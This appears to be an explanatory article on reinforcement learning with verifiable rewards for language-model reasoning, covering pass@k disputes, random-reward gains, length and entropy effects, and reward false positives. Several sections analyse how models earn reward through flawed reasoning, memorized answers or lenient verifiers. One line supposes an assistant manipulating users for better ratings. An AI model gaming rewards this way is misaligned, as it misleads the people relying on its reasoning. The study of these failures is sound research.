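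Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but does not give them new reasoning abilities. Changing the algorithm made little difference. With PPO, GRPO, RLOO and three others, the trained model's pass@1 was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's traces, raised pass@k above the base model's at every k they tested.

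This conclusion depends on k, the number of attempts per question. A base model has some chance of writing any text, so with enough attempts it could solve any question. Suppose training raises the success rate on a question from one in 10,000 to one half. At k = 256, the base model solves it only 2.5% of the time, so training appears to have added an ability. But the base model almost always solves it at k = 100,000, which makes training appear to have added only reliability. Both descriptions are correct, but the first is more useful to someone who can make only a few hundred attempts.

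Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that much longer training can uncover strategies that base models do not reach even with extensive sampling. This doesn't directly contradict the measurements by Yue and colleagues, who left open whether a model trained for longer could overtake the base model.

A single training run can also raise average accuracy without raising pass@32 on most benchmarks. *RLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Average accuracy rose on all four benchmarks, but pass@32 rose on only one.

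| Benchmark | Base model, pass@32 | After DAPO | After RLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 46.7% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| Minerva | 31.6% | 29.6% | 32.6% |
| Omni-MATH | 36.2% | 30.0% | 37.0% |
| MATH | 76.0% | 70.2% | 80.0% |

Zeng and colleagues found that the model kept learning to solve new problems during training but lost the ability to solve others, including up to 35% of the validation problems between distant points in training. Their remedy, RLoop, collects correct rollouts from several points in a run. It then fine-tunes the run's starting model on the rollouts for hard problems and begins another run from the fine-tuned model. RLoop's pass@32 was higher than the base model's on all four benchmarks, but by only about one point on two of them. Forgetting therefore seems to explain part of the narrowing, though the base model might still catch up at a larger k.

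### A two-stage explanation

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that both sides may be describing the same process at different times. They analyse the choice of a single token. If π(v) is the token's probability and A(v) its average advantage, the expected change in its logit simplifies to

η π(v) [ A(v) − Σ π(u) A(u) ]

where the sum runs over all tokens u, including v. The factor π(v) means that a rare token gets only a small push, however good it is.

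Suppose a model chooses among three methods for a problem, each represented by one token. The pushes below use a step size of 1.

| | Usual method | Poor method | Rare method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 60% | 10% | 100% |
| Early probability | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Early push on the logit | +0.099 | −0.104 | +0.005 |
| Later probability | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Later push on the logit | +0.001 | −0.005 | +0.004 |

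Early in training, the usual method gains probability so quickly that the rare method becomes less likely, even though the rare method always works. This corresponds to the narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured. Once the usual method has displaced the poor one, its success rate is barely above average, so training almost stops reinforcing it. The rare method then begins to gain on it, which fits the reports of new strategies after prolonged training.

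The later stage can occur only if the model still sometimes uses the rare method after the earlier stage. For simplicity, the table keeps the method's frequency at 1%. If it had dropped to 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would include it. The later stage also wouldn't occur if the usual method always gave the right answer, because no other method could then earn more reward. Yao and colleagues suggest updating only on rollouts with negative advantages, so that training discourages failures without concentrating on the most common success. They report that this achieves competitive accuracy and preserves much of the base model's diversity.

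This account reconciles the two findings in principle, but it does not show that the public models Yue and colleagues tested would have improved at large k with more training. It also does not apply to questions on which no sampled rollout succeeds.

### Gains from random rewards

The dispute became harder to settle when *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could improve without useful feedback. Its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. The first version of the paper also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers and 13.8 from rewarding only the format.

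In theory, a model should learn nothing from random rewards. If the reward is independent of the rollout, the expected REINFORCE update is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not bias the gradient. Individual updates still change the model, but in no consistent direction.

The *Spurious Rewards* paper attributes the gain to clipping, which this argument leaves out. With ε at 0.2, the upward push on a token stops once its probability has risen by a fifth. This limits a token that starts at 0.1 but not one that starts at 0.9, because a rise of a fifth would take it past 1. Clipping can therefore favour habits the model already has, even when the rewards carry no information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often writes code as part of its reasoning, without running it. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*,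 the share of traces with such code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, and it correlated with accuracy during training.

Others suspect that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, cites an experiment in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that incorrect rewards improved Qwen3-8B but not Llama or OLMo models, and also attributes the difference to memorization. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, arguing that its own training problems do not overlap with the datasets listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but the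 model could still have memorized the test problems.

Part of the measured gain may also come from scoring the untrained model too low. Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards* notes that critics put that model at 64.3% on MATH500, not 49.4%. If the critics are right, random rewards added about 6.5 points and correct rewards about 14. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen base models do much worse when the question is put in the official chat template. Some of the gain may therefore reflect recovery from an unsuitable prompt rather than improved reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the base model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

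But contamination and prompts cannot be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) obtained gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after training on 5 billion tokens of more selective data. They trained both on the same rollouts with the same random rewards, in 16 runs per condition.

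| Source of the rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical data, so rollout quality cannot explain the difference. But the best results are misleading on their own, because the run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points while the other 15 runs in that row gained about 0.4 points on average. Random rewards seem to have changed the model differently in different runs, and in one they happened to bring out an ability it nearly had. Choosing that run afterwards by its test score uses information about correct answers that the rewards did not contain.

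In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction apparently elicited mathematical habits that the random updates could strengthen.

In the same model series, starting accuracy was also a poor guide to how much correct rewards would help. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints each started at 3.5% accuracy on the synthetic arithmetic. After the same training procedure with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other.

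## Why do the traces grow long, and what else changes in them?

While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its outputs grew steadily from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The reward did not depend on length. *DeepSeek-R1* interprets the growth as the model learning to use more thinking time. This is plausible, but longer traces are not always better, and even those that are better may not be easier to read.

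The content of the traces changed too. Three experts chose ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" hardly occurred early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one trace the model interrupts its algebra to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", then returns to the original equation. The model wrote more text that looks like checking, but the counts don't measure how often a check found a mistake, and some of the increase may come from longer traces.

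It is not clear that reinforcement learning created the habit of checking and backtracking. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that R1-Zero started from, and found that it already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait". Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, report that Qwen2.5-32B did virtually no checking early in training but clearly backtracked later. They call this an entirely new mode of reasoning, but they illustrate it only with individual traces. A habit that occurs in one trace in a thousand would probably not appear in a handful of examples, so training could have made it common without creating it.

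Liu and colleagues also found that R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but that reflection did not necessarily correlate with higher accuracy. A model may reflect most on the questions it finds hardest, so this doesn't show that reflection is useless.

### When extra steps help

Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time on its first pass, and that checking its work corrects half of the wrong answers but makes 5% of the right ones wrong. With the check, the success rate is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%. Rollouts that include the check are rewarded more often, so training makes the words that begin a check more probable, and the traces become both longer and more accurate.

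On an easy question that the first pass gets right 98% of the time, the same check would lower the success rate to 94%. A model that could tell easy questions from hard ones would check only the hard ones, but the same parameters govern both, so learning to check hard questions can lead it to check easy ones too. R1 does use fewer tokens on simple problems, though DeepSeek acknowledges that it still overthinks some of them.

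R1-Zero's training also gives some evidence that length can help. DeepSeek capped outputs at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and then doubled the cap, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point. Some traces were evidently hitting the old cap, so part of the gain may come from letting them finish rather than from better reasoning. The word "wait" also became frequent at about the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the higher cap.

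### Why waste survives

An outcome reward does not penalize extra tokens. If a model solves a problem in 500 tokens and then restates the solution for another 1,500, it gets the same reward as if it had stopped, provided the restating doesn't change its chance of success. On average, the reward then favors neither the short version nor the long one. This fits Ran-Milo and colleagues' proof that a model can get almost full reward with traces of any length.

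A reward that doesn't penalize unnecessary text can't make traces grow by itself, but it tends to let such text stay once something else has produced it. Some versions of PPO subtract a KL penalty from the reward at every token, so a longer output accumulates a larger penalty. DeepSeek notes that this may implicitly penalize length and so prevent traces from growing. GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss instead.

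### How the loss formula can favour length

In its usual form, GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length in tokens. In the earlier group of eight rollouts with two correct, each correct rollout had an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.577. The table shows each token's share of the advantage after this division.

| | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rollout | +0.00173 | +0.00043 |
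| Wrong rollout | −0.000577 | −0.000144 |

Making a wrong rollout four times as long therefore cuts its penalty per token to a quarter. Among correct rollouts, shorter ones get stronger reinforcement per token.

These effects would cancel on average if right and wrong answers were equally common at every length, but they no longer cancel once a trace has gone well or badly. For example, a model might make an error that lowers its chance of success from 25% to 5%, then either answer at 1,000 tokens or ramble on to 4,000 without improving its chances. The average advantage is −0.46 in both cases, but this comes to −0.00046 per token for the short trace and only −0.00012 for the long one. Dividing by length therefore favours rambling after a mistake and stopping early after a good start. The overall effect on length depends on the proportion of right and wrong rollouts, and most rollouts on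 hard questions are wrong.

An experiment in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the idea that wrong answers make the traces grow longer. A simpler training method with the same division by length produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones.

Liu and colleagues proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, instead of each rollout's length, and drops the division by the standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using MATH questions and a 1-or-0 reward. With both methods, length rose along with reward at first. GRPO's outputs kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO's did not. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter and its accuracy was about the same.

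The formula explains only part of the growth, since some remained after the correction. The growth that disappeared was mostly in wrong answers and had not made the model more accurate. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that switching to the corrected formula did not change its performance comparisons.

It is uncertain how much of R1-Zero's own curve the bias explains. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, though the training code may have done so. Switching to PPO would not necessarily have avoided the bias. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source PPO implementations and found that all of them divided by length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text fills a window of fixed length.

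### DAPO and what later recipes kept

DAPO, an algorithm from Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, changes the same division differently. It adds up the terms for all the tokens in a group and divides by the group's total length. If a group consists of one rollout of 1,000 tokens and one of 4,000, GRPO gives each rollout half the weight, while DAPO gives the longer one 80%. Every token in a group counts equally, so a long wrong rollout no longer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. A group of long rollouts still gets less weight per token than a group of short ones. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a constant.

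They adopted the token-level loss partly to improve the quality of the text. Under GRPO's averaging, they saw gibberish and repeated words in very long rollouts, which the diluted penalty did little to suppress. They describe the growth in length under the token-level loss as healthier, but it raised accuracy by only one point. The table shows the AIME 2024 score, averaged over 32 attempts, as they added successive changes to the training of Qwen2.5-32B.

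| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring rollouts cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + a higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + a gradual penalty near the length limit | 41% |
| + token-level loss | 42% |
| + replacing groups that are all right or all wrong | 50% |

The largest gain came from replacing groups that give no learning signal. Because the changes build on each other, adding them in a different order might have divided the total gain differently.

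Recent recipes have adopted DAPO's corrections selectively. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses the token-level loss, the higher clipping limit and the replacement of uninformative groups. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026), which trains a model to understand short video dramas, uses only the first two. In both, the token-level loss corrects the length bias within a group, but dividing by the standard deviation still gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when outputs get longer without getting more accurate, or when the easiest questions seem to dominate the updates.

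### Entropy collapse

The traces can also become more alike as they grow. Researchers track this with entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are before each token:

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

The sum runs over every possible next token v. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a choice in which one token has probability 0.999 has an entropy of about 0.008. The figure usually reported is the average over all tokens in the rollouts. A steep fall in this average during training is called entropy collapse.

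Yu and colleagues observed entropy collapse in their first runs with PPO and GRPO, where some groups came to consist of nearly identical rollouts. The answers in such groups tend to be all correct or all incorrect, so the reward provides little training signal. This resembles the narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured with pass@k. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also links collapse to poor calibration, meaning the model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right.

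Entropy falls mainly because training rewards tokens that were already likely. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, for an entropy of 0.33. Raising the likely token to 0.95 lowers the entropy to 0.20, while raising the unlikely one to 0.2 increases it to 0.50. Successful rollouts consist mostly of tokens that were already likely, so reinforcing them usually narrows the distribution. *Revisiting Entropy* identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the fall more specifically to tokens in correct rollouts that the model already predicts with high probability. When it excluded those tokens from training, entropy rose in all three models it tested.

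Clipping makes the problem worse because it holds back unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. DAPO raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. The difference is tiny on a single batch, but it compounds. After ten batches of rising by the maximum, a token that started at a probability of 0.01 would reach 0.06 with the old limit and 0.12 with the new one. In DAPO's experiments, this change kept entropy from collapsing and added two points on AIME.

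Simpler remedies have worked less well. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent, delays the collapse but does not prevent it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that a fixed bonus for entropy is not enough either. Too much entropy is also harmful. Yu and colleagues associate it with gibberish and repetition, and they got the best results when entropy rose slowly.

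### The tokens where traces branch

Average entropy per token can be low even when the model can produce many different traces. Suppose that in a trace of 1,000 tokens, the model chooses evenly between two options at ten tokens and is certain of the rest. The average entropy is only 0.007 nats, but those ten choices allow 1,024 different traces.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) tested how much such tokens matter. It trained models with DAPO but computed the update only from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, which it calls forking tokens. The models kept the gains in reasoning, and the larger Qwen3 base models (14 and 32 billion parameters) did better than when the update used all the tokens. The outputs also got longer at every model size. Unlike the growth that Dr. GRPO removed, this growth came with equal or better accuracy.

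It makes sense that discarding 80% of the tokens does little harm, because tokens that the model is nearly certain of hardly affect the update. These low-entropy tokens are still useful in the trace, since the model has to write out its calculations even if training has little left to change in them.

High entropy shows where the model was undecided, but not which steps are good, since the choice may be between methods or just between two phrasings. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions* also warns that strengthening learning on high-entropy tokens magnifies changes in entropy and makes entropy harder to control.

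### Penalties and budgets

Trace length can be capped directly, but training software commonly treats a rollout that hits the cap as a failure, so it can penalize sound reasoning for being unfinished. Yu and colleagues first excluded unfinished rollouts from the update, which raised AIME accuracy from 30% to 36%.

They then added a gradual length penalty to the reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, changes linearly to −1 at 20,480, and stays there. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5, and a wrong one of the same length earns −1.5. Adding the penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%.

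A length penalty can thus improve accuracy, at least when it affects only very long outputs. The result doesn't show how a tighter penalty, such as one meant to halve every trace, would affect accuracy. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled its length cap, which suggests that a tight cap can limit accuracy on hard problems.

*RPO* (2026) tested a reward that compares lengths within a group. With models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the method beat GRPO and DAPO on average accuracy over three runs. Removing the length reward sometimes lowered RPO's accuracy, but because RPO also trains on partial traces, this doesn't show that the length reward would help GRPO.

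### Are unreadable traces more useful?

R1-Zero's traces were sometimes hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek suggests that the mixing may occur because the base model's training data are mostly in those two languages. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that mixing occurs mainly in the trace, while the answer tends to stay in the language of the question, as one would expect if training checks only the answer. Mixing also increased with task difficulty.

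For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the trace that are in the target language. GRPO's normalization can magnify small differences in this reward, as it does with the gradient-aligned reward. Suppose all eight rollouts for a question are correct, but four are entirely in English and four are 96% English. The first four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, so on easy questions language could determine most of the update.

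DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had trained on R1-style traces. The reward kept the traces consistent, whereas without it they became less consistent as training went on. Accuracy on mathematics was comparable with and without the reward, and accuracy on coding was slightly lower with it.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found a larger drop in performance in another setting. Forcing QwQ-32B-Preview to write only Chinese in response to Chinese prompts lowered its MATH500 score by 5.6 points. The constraint applied only during generation, so the model could not adapt to it as DeepSeek's had during training. But mixing languages may have hurt performance on a set of fill-in problems from Chinese university entrance exams, and the model did better when a separate program chose when to switch languages than when it chose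 for itself.

*x1* (2026) gives weaker evidence that mixing languages helps. On a multilingual version of AIME, training produced a net benefit of 0.85% on questions where the model mixed languages more than before, and 0.11% where it mixed them less. On grade-school problems, the figures were 0.26% and 0.21%. These differences are small, and the comparison does not show that mixing caused them.

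How hard a trace is to read therefore does not reliably show how useful it is. Switching languages can help a model, and a bilingual person can still follow the result. But Yu and colleagues treated the gibberish in their longest rollouts as a defect, and accuracy rose slightly with the loss that penalized it properly.

DeepSeek also made R1 more readable by fine-tuning the base model on rewritten traces before starting reinforcement learning again. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The table compares several stages.

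| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| After fine-tuning on rewritten traces | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

R1, the more readable model, ended up scoring higher than R1-Zero on AIME and coding and lower on the other two tests. DeepSeek attributes the initial drop to the small number of rewritten examples. Too much else changed between R1-Zero and R1 to tell from these scores how readability affected performance.

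The rewriting also changed the pronouns in the traces. R1-Zero usually writes "we" or avoids the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek cautions that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, because it mostly reflects DeepSeek's own choices and does not show that the model thinks like a person.

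## Does a right answer show that the reasoning was right?

A false positive is a rollout that earns the reward even though its reasoning contains an error. Rollout D in the baker example got both the multiplication and the subtraction wrong and still reached the correct answer, 25. Accuracy is a fair measure of how well a model reasons if false positives are rare. When they are common, training reinforces mistakes along with sound steps, and a student who studies the trace may learn something false.

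### How flawed reasoning earns full reward

The simplest way to reach a right answer without sound reasoning is to guess. Outcome rewards encourage guessing, because declining to answer earns nothing while a guess with a 10% chance of success earns 0.1 on average. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, studied this with questions that require combining facts from several documents. They proved, under idealized assumptions, that maximizing correct answers alone drives the share of refusals to zero. Their alternative reward depends on how often the model was right and wrong before training. If it was right 60% of the time and wrong 30% of the time, a right answer earns 0.3, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −0.6. Answering then has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right is above two-thirds. The full method also gives less credit to steps that the documents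 don't support. Compared with earlier RLVR methods, it lowered the rate of wrong answers by 4.7 percentage points on average and raised the rate of correct ones by 1.6.

Errors can also cancel out. In one AIME 2024 problem, each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place where a red one had been. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a solution in which Qwen2.5-32B counts the suitable colourings by number of blue corners.

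| Blue corners | Correct count | Model's count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 28 | 20 |
| 3 | 56 | 40 |
| 4 | 22 | 46 |
| Total | 115 | 115 |

The model wrongly excludes 24 colourings with two or three blue corners and counts 24 too many with four blue corners. These errors cancel exactly, so its total is correct and it gets the right probability, 115/256. This may not be luck, because the model could have seen the answer in its training data.

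A model can also earn the reward by recognizing a familiar problem. On an AIME problem about a tetrahedron, the same model writes a wrong volume formula and a determinant with wrong entries, evaluates neither, and then gives the correct answer, 104. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* lists such shortcuts and memorized solutions among the behaviors that a good reward should discourage.

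A lenient verifier can even reward a wrong output. For example, a sorting program that crashes on empty lists can pass if none of the tests includes an empty list. Rad and colleagues expect test coverage to get worse as problems get harder.

### Why sound reasoning can still win

Rewarding correct answers can still improve a model's reasoning even if flawed reasoning sometimes earns the reward. This can happen when, for example, 30% of the model's traces for a question are sound and lead to the right answer 90% of the time, while the other 70% are flawed and lead to it 20% of the time.

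| | Sound traces | Flawed traces |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, out of 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Chance of a right answer | 90% | 20% |
| Rewarded rollouts | 27 | 14 |
| Average advantage | +0.49 | −0.21 |

The mean reward is 0.41. Of the 41 rewarded rollouts, 14 (34%) are false positives, with flawed reasoning but a correct answer. Each gets an advantage of +0.59, the same as a rollout with sound reasoning and a correct answer. But the other 56 flawed rollouts fail and get −0.41 each, so the average advantage of a flawed rollout is −0.21. Training therefore shifts the model towards sound reasoning. If the success rates of sound and flawed rollouts stay the same, false positives fall to about 5% of rewarded rollouts once 80% of all rollouts are sound.

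Wen and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem about GRPO. Write c for the share of sound traces, α for their success rate and β for the success rate of flawed ones. With large groups, the average advantages are

sound: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

flawed: −c(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, sound traces gain on average and flawed ones lose. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether α really is greater than β. Wen and colleagues expect this because pretraining on large amounts of text teaches a model which conclusions follow from which arguments. They acknowledge that it may fail where a bias from pretraining happens to give right answers, and that training could then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

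### Counting only sound successes

Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, a stricter version of pass@k, to test the argument. Under this metric, an attempt succeeds only if both the trace and the answer are correct. Suppose a model attempts a question 1,024 times and gets ten right answers, only one of them with a sound trace. A random selection of 100 of these attempts contains a right answer about 64% of the time, but one with a sound trace only about 10% of the time.

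They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the model that Yu and colleagues had trained from it using DAPO. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each trace three times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one as k grew, the same pattern seen in the dispute over whether RLVR adds new abilities. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on MATH500 and on AMC23, another competition set, and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

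These results depend on the judge, which may have widened the gap by being too strict. Its instructions list missing steps as an error, and a model trained to write long traces probably leaves out fewer steps, so part of the gap may reflect more complete writing rather than more valid reasoning. Leniency is a less likely explanation, because accepting flawed traces would mostly help the base model, which has more of them among its right answers. Judging each trace three times reduces random errors, but a judge that cannot recognize a certain kind of mistake will probably miss it all three times. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand and found the judge fairly reliable.

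They also repeated the DAPO training and tracked the traces throughout. The share of right answers with sound traces rose from the first steps, as the theorem predicts. But after 180 steps, when the model almost always answered most of the easier training questions correctly, a substantial fraction of those right answers still had flawed traces. On harder questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of right answers with sound traces.

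Further training on the easier questions would do little to remove these flaws, because groups in which every answer is right give GRPO no learning signal.

### When a shortcut works as well

If flawed traces succeed as often as sound ones, α − β is zero and the reward has no average effect on the soundness of the reasoning. This can happen when a model has memorized the answer and gives it after almost any trace. If α − β is small, the effect is weak. If flawed traces in the earlier example succeeded 85% of the time instead of 20%, the average advantages would be +0.035 for sound traces and −0.015 for flawed ones, a fourteenth of their previous size.

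The theorem also treats all flawed traces as one group, which can hide a successful shortcut. In the table below, flawed traces still make up 70% of the total and succeed 20% of the time on average.

| Kind of trace | Share | Chance of a right answer | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30% | 90% | +0.49 |
| Flawed shortcut | 10% | 95% | +0.54 |
| Other flawed traces | 60% | 7.5% | −0.335 |

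Sound reasoning becomes more common at first, as the theorem predicts, but so does the shortcut. Suppose the other flawed traces then disappear, leaving three sound traces for every shortcut. The mean reward is now 0.91, so the average advantage is about −0.01 for sound traces and +0.04 for the shortcut. From then on, training favours the shortcut. Wen and colleagues expect the gap between α and β to widen during training, but here it reverses because the only flawed traces left are those that usually reach the right answer.

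It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. Wen and colleagues measured how many right answers had sound traces, but that does not give α and β separately. Uesato and colleagues expected mathematics to be a favourable case, because a wrong step usually makes a right answer less likely. They expected the link between sound reasoning and good outcomes to be weaker elsewhere. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction ratings.

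### An early measurement with human judges

Uesato and colleagues measured false positives in 2022. For each of ten models, they took 200 grade-school problems that the model had answered correctly and asked human annotators to look for mistakes in the steps. The trace error below is the share of these right answers with at least one wrong step. Each model had 70 billion parameters and produced 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

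| Training | Selection | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
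| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two models gave almost the same number of wrong final answers, but the one trained only on answers more often reached a right answer with a wrong step in its reasoning. It did so on about 15 of every 100 problems, compared with about 9 for the model that imitated human solutions. The annotators often disagreed about what was an error, but the answer-trained model did worse whether an error counted only when both annotators marked it (7.9% compared with 4.8%) or when at least one did (31.7% compared with 18.0%).

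This is only indirect evidence about RLVR as developers now practise it. The training resembled *STaR*, so failed rollouts did not push the model away from bad reasoning, as they would with a negative advantage. The table also compares different training methods and does not show whether answer-only training improved or worsened this model's reasoning. For the model that had first learned from human solutions, adding answer-based training changed the trace error only from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not statistically significant.

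The reward models give some support to Wen and colleagues' premise. An outcome reward model learns to predict, after each step, whether the final answer will be right. Surprisingly, its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer. At least on these problems, sound steps and right answers occurred together often enough for a model to learn to recognize sound steps from final-answer labels. Reinforcement learning against this reward model, which also selected the answers, reduced the answer-trained model's trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

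### What happens when the task is a proof

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, give two reasons for moving beyond final-answer rewards. A model can reach a correct answer "through flawed logic or fortunate errors", and many theorems have no numerical answer to check. They report that models trained on final answers can do well in competitions that mark only the answer, but still often write invalid proofs and often accept incorrect proofs as valid even when the flaws are obvious.

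To address this, DeepSeek trained a language model to verify proofs. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound overall but with small errors or gaps, and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier listed the problems it found in a proof and gave a score, and it received more reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians'.

This reward has the same weakness as an outcome reward for mathematics, because the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while listing problems it did not have. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. When they included the second model's verdict in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained equally accurate. The second model also produced these quality ratings, so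 they are not an independent check.

The proof-writing model then trained against the verifier. It wrote a proof followed by an assessment of its own work, and its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its critique

If a model writes a fatally flawed proof, identifies the flaw and scores the proof 0, it can receive a reward of up to 0.24. If it scores the same proof 1, it receives nothing. A complete proof with an accurate assessment receives a reward of 1. The reward therefore encourages the model to admit errors, and even more to fix them.

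In November 2025, the resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the scores don't depend on DeepSeek's own verifier. The system needed a great deal of computation to reach them. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The hardest olympiad problems remained difficult for it. These scores are nearly a year old, so they are best treated as a minimum for what proof-writing models can do now.

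DeepSeek's results show that a model can learn to write rigorous proofs when the reward depends on rigour. DeepSeek did not train an otherwise identical model on final answers and then have mathematicians mark its proofs, so the results do not establish that grading the steps was necessary. The verifier also grades only the finished proof and the self-assessment, so errors in any exploratory reasoning before them need not reduce the reward.

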